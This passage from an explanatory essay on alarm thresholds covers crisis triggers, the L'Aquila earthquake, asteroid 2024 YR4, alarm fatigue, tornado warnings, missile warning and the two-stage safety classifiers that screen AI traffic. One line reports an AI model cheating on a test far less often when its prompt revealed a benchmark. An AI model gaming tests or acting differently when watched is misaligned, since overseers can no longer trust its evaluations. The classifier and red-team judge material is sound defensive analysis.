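| 3.8 to 12.7 | High trigger |
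| 12.7 to 66.5 | Low trigger |
| Above 66.5 | React all the time |

Sarlin also let policymakers give some observations more weight, for example crises in large economies.

There have been too few crises to determine the best trigger precisely. If each country has one crisis every 30 years, 18 countries would have only about 23 crises in 38 years. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, warn that thresholds chosen from past crises are unstable as new data arrive. One alternative they consider is to estimate the probability of a crisis and set the threshold in advance from the policymaker's preferences alone.

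The response to a signal can also be gradual. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published a guide for raising banks' capital requirements when lending grows unusually fast. The extra requirement starts when the ratio of credit to GDP is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and rises steadily to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. National regulators can depart from the guide and can release the capital if the warning proves false.

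### Earthquakes and L'Aquila

Earthquakes cluster, so a series of small ones raises the chance of a large one nearby. But that chance typically stays below 1% a day, according to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011). The commission therefore distinguished a prediction, which states whether an earthquake will happen, from a forecast, which gives its probability. If the probability is always low, any rule for when to sound an alarm will either produce many false alarms or miss many earthquakes.

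California adopted graded alerts for the southern San Andreas fault in 1991. The table shows how often each level had been reached by the time the commission wrote its report almost 20 years later.

| Level | Chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within three days | How often |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% to 1% | Common, with no formal alert |
| C | 1% to 5% | About ten times |
| B | 5% to 25% | Twice |
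| A | Over 25% | Never |

In March 2009, more than 50 small earthquakes struck near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault. California's expert council put the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days at 1% to 5%, 100 to 500 times the usual rate. No larger earthquake followed, but that was the most likely outcome and doesn't show that the alert was a mistake. If the probabilities for all 12 or so alerts at levels B and C were right, we would expect between 0.2 and 1 of them to have come before a major earthquake.

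California's system also had weaknesses. The council's advice took a full day to reach the state's field offices in the south, and similar events led to different responses. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake near Bombay Beach in 2001 prompted a formal public advisory, but a stronger one in 2009, closer to the fault, did not.

Italian officials handled a similar situation differently a few weeks later. Small earthquakes had become more frequent around the city of L'Aquila since January. Gioacchino Giuliani, a laboratory technician, predicted a larger one from his measurements of radon gas. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, but some people left their towns. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department brought its advisory commission to the city to reassure the public. The commission concluded, correctly, that small earthquakes are not a sure sign of a large one. But Bernardo De Bernardinis,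 the department's deputy head, wrongly told reporters that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy.

Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, describes how Vincenzo Vittorini's family had debated whether to spend the night outdoors, as people in the area often did after strong tremors. Vittorini remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay in their apartment. The building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter.

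Jordan, who chaired the international commission, estimates that the tremors raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps a hundredfold. Even so, an alarm a week beforehand would have been more than 100 times as likely to be false as true. Jordan thinks Giuliani's predictions led officials to answer whether a large earthquake was coming, when they should have told people that the danger had risen and how to prepare.

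### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worth the cost?

van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, compared the cost of evacuation with the lives it could save. They found that evacuation rarely pays, and that future measures should focus on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil.

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, returned to the case with a new model. They estimate that an earthquake this large normally strikes the area about once in 1,200 years, a chance of roughly 0.0002% a day. (Their text gives 0.002%, apparently by mistake.) Just before the earthquake, standard models gave a chance of 0.005% to 0.01% a day. Their own model, which also accounts for the unusually high share of stronger tremors, gave 0.45%, about 2,000 times the normal rate.

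A simplified version of their calculation shows why buildings matter so much. Moving a person out for a day is worthwhile if the chance of an earthquake, multiplied by the chance that it would kill that person indoors and by the value of a life, exceeds the cost. If a life is valued at $1 million, as in the study, evacuation is worthwhile only when the chance that the earthquake would kill the person indoors is above the figure in the table.

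| Cost per person per day | If the chance of an earthquake is 0.01% | If it is 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 0.4% |
| $50 | 50% | 1.1% |
| $500 | Never worthwhile | 11% |

With the new model, Gulia and colleagues found that evacuating people from the weakest buildings, such as those with adobe or dry-stone walls, would have been justified three days before the earthquake at a cost of $50 per person per day. Placing a higher value on life would justify more evacuations. At $10 million per life, every percentage in the table falls to a tenth of its listed value, and a family deciding whether to sleep in its car may well use a value above $10 million.

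This result is less useful for predicting the next earthquake than it looks. The model succeeded on one sequence that the researchers already knew had ended in disaster. They acknowledge that it still needs testing on many others, including ones that no large earthquake followed, so its false-positive rate is unknown. By their own figures, the chance that no such earthquake would strike that day was still more than 99%.

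In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence. Between the two rulings, officials in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, evacuated people for an earthquake that never came, as the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* describes. Franco Gabrielli, who then led the Civil Protection Department, blamed the verdict for the alarmism. The threat of prison had made a missed earthquake much worse for officials, while residents bore most of the harm from a false alarm. Jordan's main lesson from L'Aquila is that scientists should report the probability and leave civil authorities to weigh the consequences.

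### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres across and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 km away. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed with a related group of space agencies on what to do in such a case.

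| Estimated threat | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| Over 1% chance, object over 10 metres | Notify the United Nations, which informs governments |
| Over 1% chance, object over 50 metres | Space agencies consider planning a mission |
| Over 10% chance, within 20 years | Prepare on the ground |

The United Nations (2017) paper that set out these levels describes 1% as a compromise between being overly alarmist and warning too late. The chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Three centres had been calculating it independently, and IAWN waited for them to agree before sending its first-ever notification, on 29 January. According to IAWN (2025), a 1% chance for an object of this size comes up about once in 50 years. If such estimates are accurate, a notification like this would be followed by an impact about once in 5,000 years.

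IAWN's notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3%. It said the figure might rise to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall below 1%. The table combines IAWN's figures with the daily ones in Sky at Night Magazine.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
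| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

An asteroid's estimated chance of impact normally rises before it falls, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains. Astronomers calculate a range of places where the asteroid could be when it passes, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that range that Earth covers. If the range is 100 Earth-widths long, the chance is about 1%. If new observations shrink the range to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the range no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

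We can calculate in advance that most notifications will end this way. Out of 1,000 asteroids with a 1.3% chance of impact, 13 would hit Earth. All 13 would first reach a 10% chance, and only one in ten asteroids at that level hits. At most about 130 of the 1,000 can therefore reach 10%, so at least 87% of notifications will never lead to preparations on the ground.

Governments spent almost nothing responding to the warning, which was 98.7% likely to be false when IAWN raised it. In early February the space agencies decided it was too early for immediate action, although the asteroid might have been large enough to meet their criteria, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Astronomers kept observing, and on 24 February IAWN withdrew the warning in its *Final Notification* (2025).

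### Responses that escalate in steps

The asteroid plan worked because each response was roughly proportionate to the probability of an impact. The same reasoning explains the polygraph committee's advice to investigate before punishing, and the case for phoning patients without sending them to hospital.

The action threshold can be extended to give the probability p at which to move from one step to the next. If a cheap response costs C₁ and prevents a share e₁ of the loss L, and an expensive one costs C₂ and prevents a share e₂, the expensive one is better when

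p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁) × L).

In the previous section's invented example, better security prevents 1% of the loss and is worthwhile when the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 4,000. If the government can choose only one response, the one-year halt to training becomes the better choice above 1 in 145. If security prevented 5% of the loss, that threshold would rise to 1 in 80. A more effective cheap response therefore raises the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the expensive one.

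The first step is especially useful if it provides information, as further observations of the asteroid did. Polygraph screening lacks a good second test, so its alarms lead to slow investigations that may not settle much. Responding in steps also takes time. Astronomers had almost eight years before the possible impact, whereas officers who receive a missile warning may have only minutes.

A plan also needs a fixed response to each level. California had probability levels without fixed responses, which is one reason its advisories were inconsistent. *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence* (Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer, 2016) proposes alarm levels based on the same cost-benefit method as the L'Aquila studies. In its scenario, a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more would justify evacuating the centre of a city before an earthquake of magnitude 6.6.

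### Where the comparison with AI fails

People in most of these fields have seen the event they try to predict. Doctors can count suicides, and economists can count financial crises. Geologists have found traces of four earlier ruptures on the fault that caused the L'Aquila earthquake, which suggest a rupture every 500 to 2,000 years. That range includes the 1,200-year interval that Gulia and colleagues calculated from small earthquakes. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so developers can count an indicator's false alarms but can't measure what share of catastrophes it would catch.

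Astronomers could estimate the probability of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 without relying on a record of past impacts, because they have tested the laws of motion on a great many orbits. AI researchers have no comparably reliable theory for turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

The polygraph is the closest match to AI warnings. Nobody knew how many spies there were, so the committee had to assume a number, and most of its evidence came from staged lies. Unlike an asteroid, whose path doesn't depend on who is watching it, a spy can also learn to beat the test. AI developers may face the same problem, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often in one informal test when its prompt identified the task as a benchmark.

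AI could also advance too quickly for a graded plan to work. In AISI's network test, OpenAI's models went from no successes to almost complete success in one generation. A plan with one response at 25% success and another at 50% would have triggered both at once.

Seismologists can also estimate the rate of large earthquakes by counting small ones, because an active fault system has about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. Nobody has found a similar relationship between small and large AI incidents, so we can't yet estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting misbehaving agents.

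## Do repeated false alarms make people stop responding?

The calculations so far assume that someone acts on every alarm that deserves a response. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy falsely shouts that a wolf is attacking his flock. The villagers run to help two or three times, then ignore him when a wolf really comes. If people treat other alarms the same way, an indicator prevents less harm than we would calculate from its error rates.

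In the cry-wolf effect, people lose trust in a warning system after false alarms and become less likely to act on the next warning. Alarm fatigue is a medical term for slower or weaker responses by people who hear many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris et al., 2014) describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day could recall hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

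### Discounting and overload

People might respond less because they discount an unreliable alarm. Someone who has learned that 1 alarm in 100 is true has good reason to take the next one less seriously. People might also respond less because they are overloaded. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes how alarms from several patients can sound at once, so that a nurse has to choose between them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* attributes alarm fatigue to both the number of alarms and their low PPV, but says that evidence on the strength of the link is lacking.

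Discounting should make the response depend on the PPV, however many alarms there are, while overload should make it depend on the number of alarms, even when all of them are true. A reviewer who needs five minutes per alarm can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so if 200 arrive, at least 104 go unread.

A person who can't tell one alarm from another should respond to all of them if the PPV is above the action threshold, and to none if it is below. Responding to a random half is never the best policy. Responding to only some alarms can make sense when something else, such as the type of alarm, shows which ones are more likely to matter.

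### Nurses and patient monitors

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one from them about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth could set one off. One patient, whose weak heart signal the monitor misread, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false.

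Even true alarms did not always signal an emergency. The team confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The study did not measure how nurses responded.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured whether nurses respond more slowly after repeated alarms that need no action. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for 210 hours, and timed how long a nurse took to reach the room, or look in, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward needed any action. The table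 gives their statistical model's estimate of the average response time, by the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly doubled or tripled, which is consistent with alarm fatigue. But the study included too few nurses to adjust for workload or how ill each child was, so a busy shift could explain part of the pattern. On the ward, the median response was slightly faster in the group exposed to the most false alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group exposed to the fewest (9.8). The overall slowdown came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took almost an hour or more.

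The same group then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children, and this time adjusted for other factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or 1 in 235, needed action. The number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference. The median response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached a child with a lethal-arrhythmia alarm in 1.2 minutes. For alarms that really did need action, the average was under one minute, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

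The nurses seem to have been discounting alarms sensibly rather than ignoring them. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, checking all of them would take nearly eight hours of nursing time for each one that needed action. The nurses seem to have judged which alarms mattered and gone to those first. Nurses with less than a year's experience, who had had less time to learn which alarms mattered, responded in 4.4 minutes, against 8.8 for the others. Overload probably also slowed responses, since nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes and those with more than two took 10.6. Fifty alarms are too few to show how often this kind of judgement fails.

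### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, a share the National Weather Service calls the false alarm ratio. This ratio is one minus the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is different from the false-positive rate.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio where each tornado struck. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that false alarms raised casualties by making people less likely to respond.

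For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. Where the false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that people took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they sheltered were about 39% lower. But people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the ratio was above 50% in most of their counties. People's perception of how often false alarms happened did not predict how they responded.

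That is odd, because the cry-wolf effect should work through what people believe. The team urged caution about the result, with good reason. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. The false alarm ratio also varied only between the 17 counties in the sample, so the 804 interviews provide less evidence than 804 independent observations would.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in four online surveys and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. The ratio averaged almost 90%, but respondents guessed 39%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. When asked how false alarms affect them, 57.9% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while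 44.3% said they would be more critical of those warnings.

People's accounts of their own behaviour are weak evidence, so the surveys can't rule out the effect that Simmons and Sutter found in the casualty figures. Trainor and colleagues report that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either. False alarms may well make some people less likely to shelter, but the studies disagree on whether the effect is large enough to detect.

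### Volunteers and security analysts

Laboratory experiments give a clearer result, because researchers control how many alarms are true. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms.

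Responding to alarms only as often as they prove true, which psychologists call probability matching, does avoidable harm. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, and that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten. Responding to every alarm results in 75 units of harm, and ignoring them all results in 250. Responding to a random quarter results in about 206, much closer to the worst policy than to the best.

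False alarms and misses also damage trust in different ways. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* uses the psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is how people act when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is how they act when it is silent. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while frequent misses mainly reduce reliance. Raising the trigger to restore compliance may reduce reliance, because it causes more misses.

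Analysts who watch an organisation's computer network for attacks face conditions like those of the volunteers, but for years. In the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The participants described very high rates of false alarms, each of which someone had to check by hand. They attributed most of these to what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects suspicious behaviour that turns out to be legitimate in that organisation, such as a network scan run by the company's own engineer. The study records analysts' opinions of their alarms and doesn't measure how many real attacks analysts miss.

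Reviewers who read conversations flagged by a misuse classifier do similar work. In the third section's example, reading the flagged conversations cost about $50,000 and prevented $495,000 of losses. If tired reviewers overlooked half of the true alarms, the benefit would fall to $247,500, still well above the cost. The benefit would fall below the cost only if they overlooked more than about 90%.

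### How lost responses change the best trigger point

The usual rule is to warn whenever the event's probability is above the action threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed one assumption behind this rule by making the share of people who respond to a warning depend on the forecaster's trigger, since a lower trigger means more false alarms.

Suppose a town faces 190 occasions on which the chance of a damaging storm is 5% or more. Each time, a household can spend $40 on protection that saves it $1,000 if the storm comes. The action threshold is therefore 4%, so responding is worthwhile on all 190 occasions.

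| Chance of a storm | Occasions | Storms | Net saving for a household that always responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | $4,600 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | $4,800 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | $3,000 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | $1,000 |

The next table gives the average net saving per household for each trigger under three assumptions. In the first, everyone always responds. In the second, the response rate falls by 0.7 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the share of warnings that are false. In the third, people match their response rate to the share of warnings that are true, as most of the volunteers did.

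| Warn at or above | Warnings that are true | Everyone responds | Response falls | Response matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $4,600 | $2,990 | $2,300 |
| 20% | 28% | $9,400 | $4,630 | **$2,585** |
| 10% | 18% | $12,400 | **$5,263** | $2,204 |
| 5% | 11% | **$13,400** | $5,057 | $1,481 |

The best trigger rises from 5% to 10% and then to 20% as people become less tolerant of false alarms. Warnings close to the action threshold save very little, and dropping them raises the response to more important warnings. But a higher trigger recovers only a small part of the loss. Even with the best trigger, households that match their responses save less than a fifth of what they could.

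The National Weather Service raised its threshold for tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Between 2011 and 2015, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. If each correct warning covers one tornado, then for every 100 tornadoes, false alarms fell from about 203 to about 135 and misses rose by 17. The service avoided about four false alarms for each extra miss.

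A missed tornado is surely more than four times as bad as a false alarm, so the change makes sense only if it leads more people to respond. To protect as many people with 58 warnings as with 75, the response rate would have to rise by about 29%, for example from 50% to 65%. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise sheltering from 50% to only about 54%. The case for the change is better if most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. Simmons defended the change, telling the Monitor that tornadoes are more likely to kill where false alarms are common. But in a 2009 paper, he and Sutter concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

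Misses can reduce trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. If misses reduce trust as much as false alarms do, raising the trigger may not increase the response.

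### False alarms that leave trust intact

Some people don't blame someone for a justified warning when nothing happens. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm is, 41.1% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35.2% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. Officially, both kinds count as false alarms. In a study by Lim and colleagues, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

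The briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends telling the public why false alarms happened. It gives the same advice for near misses, which it defines as events that came without a warning and could have caused harm but did not. When Trainor and colleagues carried out their study, the National Weather Service had no routine way of telling people that a warning had been false, or why.

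In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes recommended salt when no frost followed. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), false alarms had only a subtle effect on whether people followed the advice, and adding the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms did. A probability also lets each person apply their own action threshold, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate.

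*Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) notes from earlier research that people still don't make full use of probabilities. The evidence that explaining false alarms afterwards helps is also weaker than the advice suggests. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were justified were no more likely to take protective action than people who didn't.

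### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a conference in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had also once feared that trains and electricity would end the world.

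Defenders of the advocates reply that critics rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. The best-known warnings gave no date. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but it did not predict a catastrophe if they refused. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. As for trains, some Victorian doctors thought that rail travel could drive passengers mad, which is a far smaller harm than human extinction.

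The critics have a point about some proposals. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy group, recommended strict controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Some models already in public use exceeded that threshold, and nothing terrible came of them. Other warnings are impossible to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI could improve itself and disempower humanity at almost any point, but he has declined to give dates, so a year without a catastrophe can't prove him wrong.

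A year without a catastrophe should count more heavily against a warning that gave a higher probability of one. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible at first. One gives a fixed chance of catastrophe each year, and the other says the chance is almost zero. The table shows the probability, after several years without a catastrophe, that the first forecaster is right.

| First forecaster's yearly chance | After 3 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
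|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 1% | 49% | 47% |

Three years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a forecast of a 50% chance each year, but almost no evidence against a forecast of 1%. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. Most of the advocates fear future systems, and a harmless year with weaker models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

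A precaution is harder to judge than a forecast, because it can prevent the event that would have shown it was needed. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored dates with two-digit years. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. Countries such as Italy spent much less on repairs and also had few problems. This rough comparison suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was wasted.

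OpenAI's delay in releasing its text generator GPT-2 is one of the few AI precautions that has been tested in this way. In February 2019 the company held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones, and no wave of harm followed. The concern now looks exaggerated, although OpenAI had presented misuse only as a possibility. The pause that the 2023 letter asked for never happened, so we can't know what it would have achieved. Laboratories went on to release much more powerful models without a catastrophe, which counts against anyone who was nearly certain of disaster but hardly against someone who thought the risk was 1%.

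Lambert's account of 2026, in which one resignation made existing fears of AI spread rapidly, suggests that earlier warnings hadn't made the public stop listening. But it is easier to get people's attention than to get them to act, and the tornado studies show that people's opinion of a warning system can be a poor predictor of what they do.

Christiano's estimate will soon be open to the same charge. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, so by his own account there will most likely be no takeover by late 2027. That outcome would not make his warning a false alarm, just as the absence of a large earthquake did not make the 2009 Bombay Beach alert a mistake.

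## How can alarms be made more reliable?

To raise PPV, an operator has to raise either the indicator's likelihood ratio or the prior odds of the event. Extra checks, independent evidence and better instruments raise the likelihood ratio. Monitoring cases where the event is more common raises the prior odds.

### Two-stage screening

Two-stage screening applies a quick check to every case and a stricter check only to the cases that the first one flags. The alarm goes off only if both checks flag the case. If the checks err independently, their sensitivities and false-positive rates both multiply, and therefore so do their likelihood ratios.

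*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from security testing, where one program tries to trick an AI model and another judges whether the trick worked. Simple judges look for telltale phrases, which also appear in harmless replies. The example assumes that 5% of attempts succeed, that a simple judge counts 90% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones as successes, and that a stricter judge counts 85% and 10%.

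| Per 1,000 attempts | Real successes reported | Failures reported as successes | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 45 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 3 | 14% |
| Cheap judge, then strict judge | 38 of 50 | 29 of 950 | 25.5 | 57% |

Sensitivity falls from 90% to 76.5%, because the strict judge discards some real successes and cannot recover the ones that the cheap judge missed. The strict judge removes about 256 false alarms but adds about seven misses, so it is worth adding unless a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. This trade-off improves as successes get rarer. If only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the strict judge would remove about 20,000 false alarms for each extra miss.

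An operator can limit the misses by setting a loose trigger on the first check. This does little harm, because a false alarm there only sends the case to the stricter second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an advantage of the system the company built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first check in that system takes little extra compute because it is a probe on numbers that Claude already computes while it answers.

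*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on a month of real traffic that began in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic described in 2025. At those rates, the newer system would make about 55,000 closer checks and raise 500 flags in a million exchanges.

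Most of those flags may still be false. If 1 exchange in 1,000,000 is truly dangerous, at most 1 flag in 500 is true, compared with at most 1 in 3,800 at the older system's flag rate. For half of the flags to be true, the flag rate would have to fall another 250-fold, to 2 in a million.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the second stage's effect. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and compared it with three newer ones. They paid testers to look for serious gaps in each.

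| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious gaps per million attempts | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe as the first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Moving from one classifier to two stages left the gaps and the flag rate almost unchanged. It reduced computing, although part of that reduction came from other improvements made at the same time. In the two-stage design without a probe, the small classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so reading everything with the small classifier took 77% of the total computing. Using the probe instead removes most of that, because it needs almost no computing.

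The last row's figure for gaps is uncertain because it comes from a single gap in about 198,000 attempts. If the rate were the same as the rebuilt older design's, testers would have found three or four gaps on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

### Independent evidence and missile warning

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the checks make different mistakes. In the security-testing example, the strict judge might copy the cheap judge's verdict in some cases and reach its own in the rest.

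| Verdicts copied | PPV |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% |
| All | 14% |

Copying one verdict in ten removes more than a third of the gain. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same underlying model come close to the bottom row of the table. They advise using a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

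The designers of the US missile warning system used different kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground tracked the missile itself (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Natural sources of heat could fool a satellite but would not show up on radar as an approaching missile. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to report an attack (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012), but the moon does not look like a rocket motor to a heat sensor.

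Officers evaluated the readings in steps, bringing in more senior people at each one.

| Conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | Who took part | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, about a sensor reading or a change to the sensors | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| About a possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The President as well | Never |

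None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. Of the four that reached senior officers, one was a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, one was a Soviet training launch, and two were faults inside the warning system.

A missed attack and a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm would both have been catastrophes. If a mistaken launch does as much harm as the attack itself, the action threshold is at least 100%, so no alarm could justify launching on a comparison of harms alone. That comparison leaves out deterrence, the usual reason for threatening to retaliate. Starting the bombers' engines so that they could escape would do far less harm if the alarm was false, and commanders did that on much weaker evidence.

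Separate data sources helped officers identify a false alarm on 3 June 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. The data came through the computers of NORAD, the US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre. The command posts also received data directly from satellites and from radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, and those displays showed no launches. The missile counts from NORAD followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Within minutes, officers at all the posts had concluded that the warning was false.

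Investigators traced the false warning to a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Afterwards NORAD changed the format, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.

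An incident the previous November shows why warning sources need to be independent. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test got into the live warning system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that NORAD's headquarters, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland all showed the same massive attack, and that at least ten fighters took off. The centres' agreement added nothing to the evidence because all three were displaying the same simulated data.

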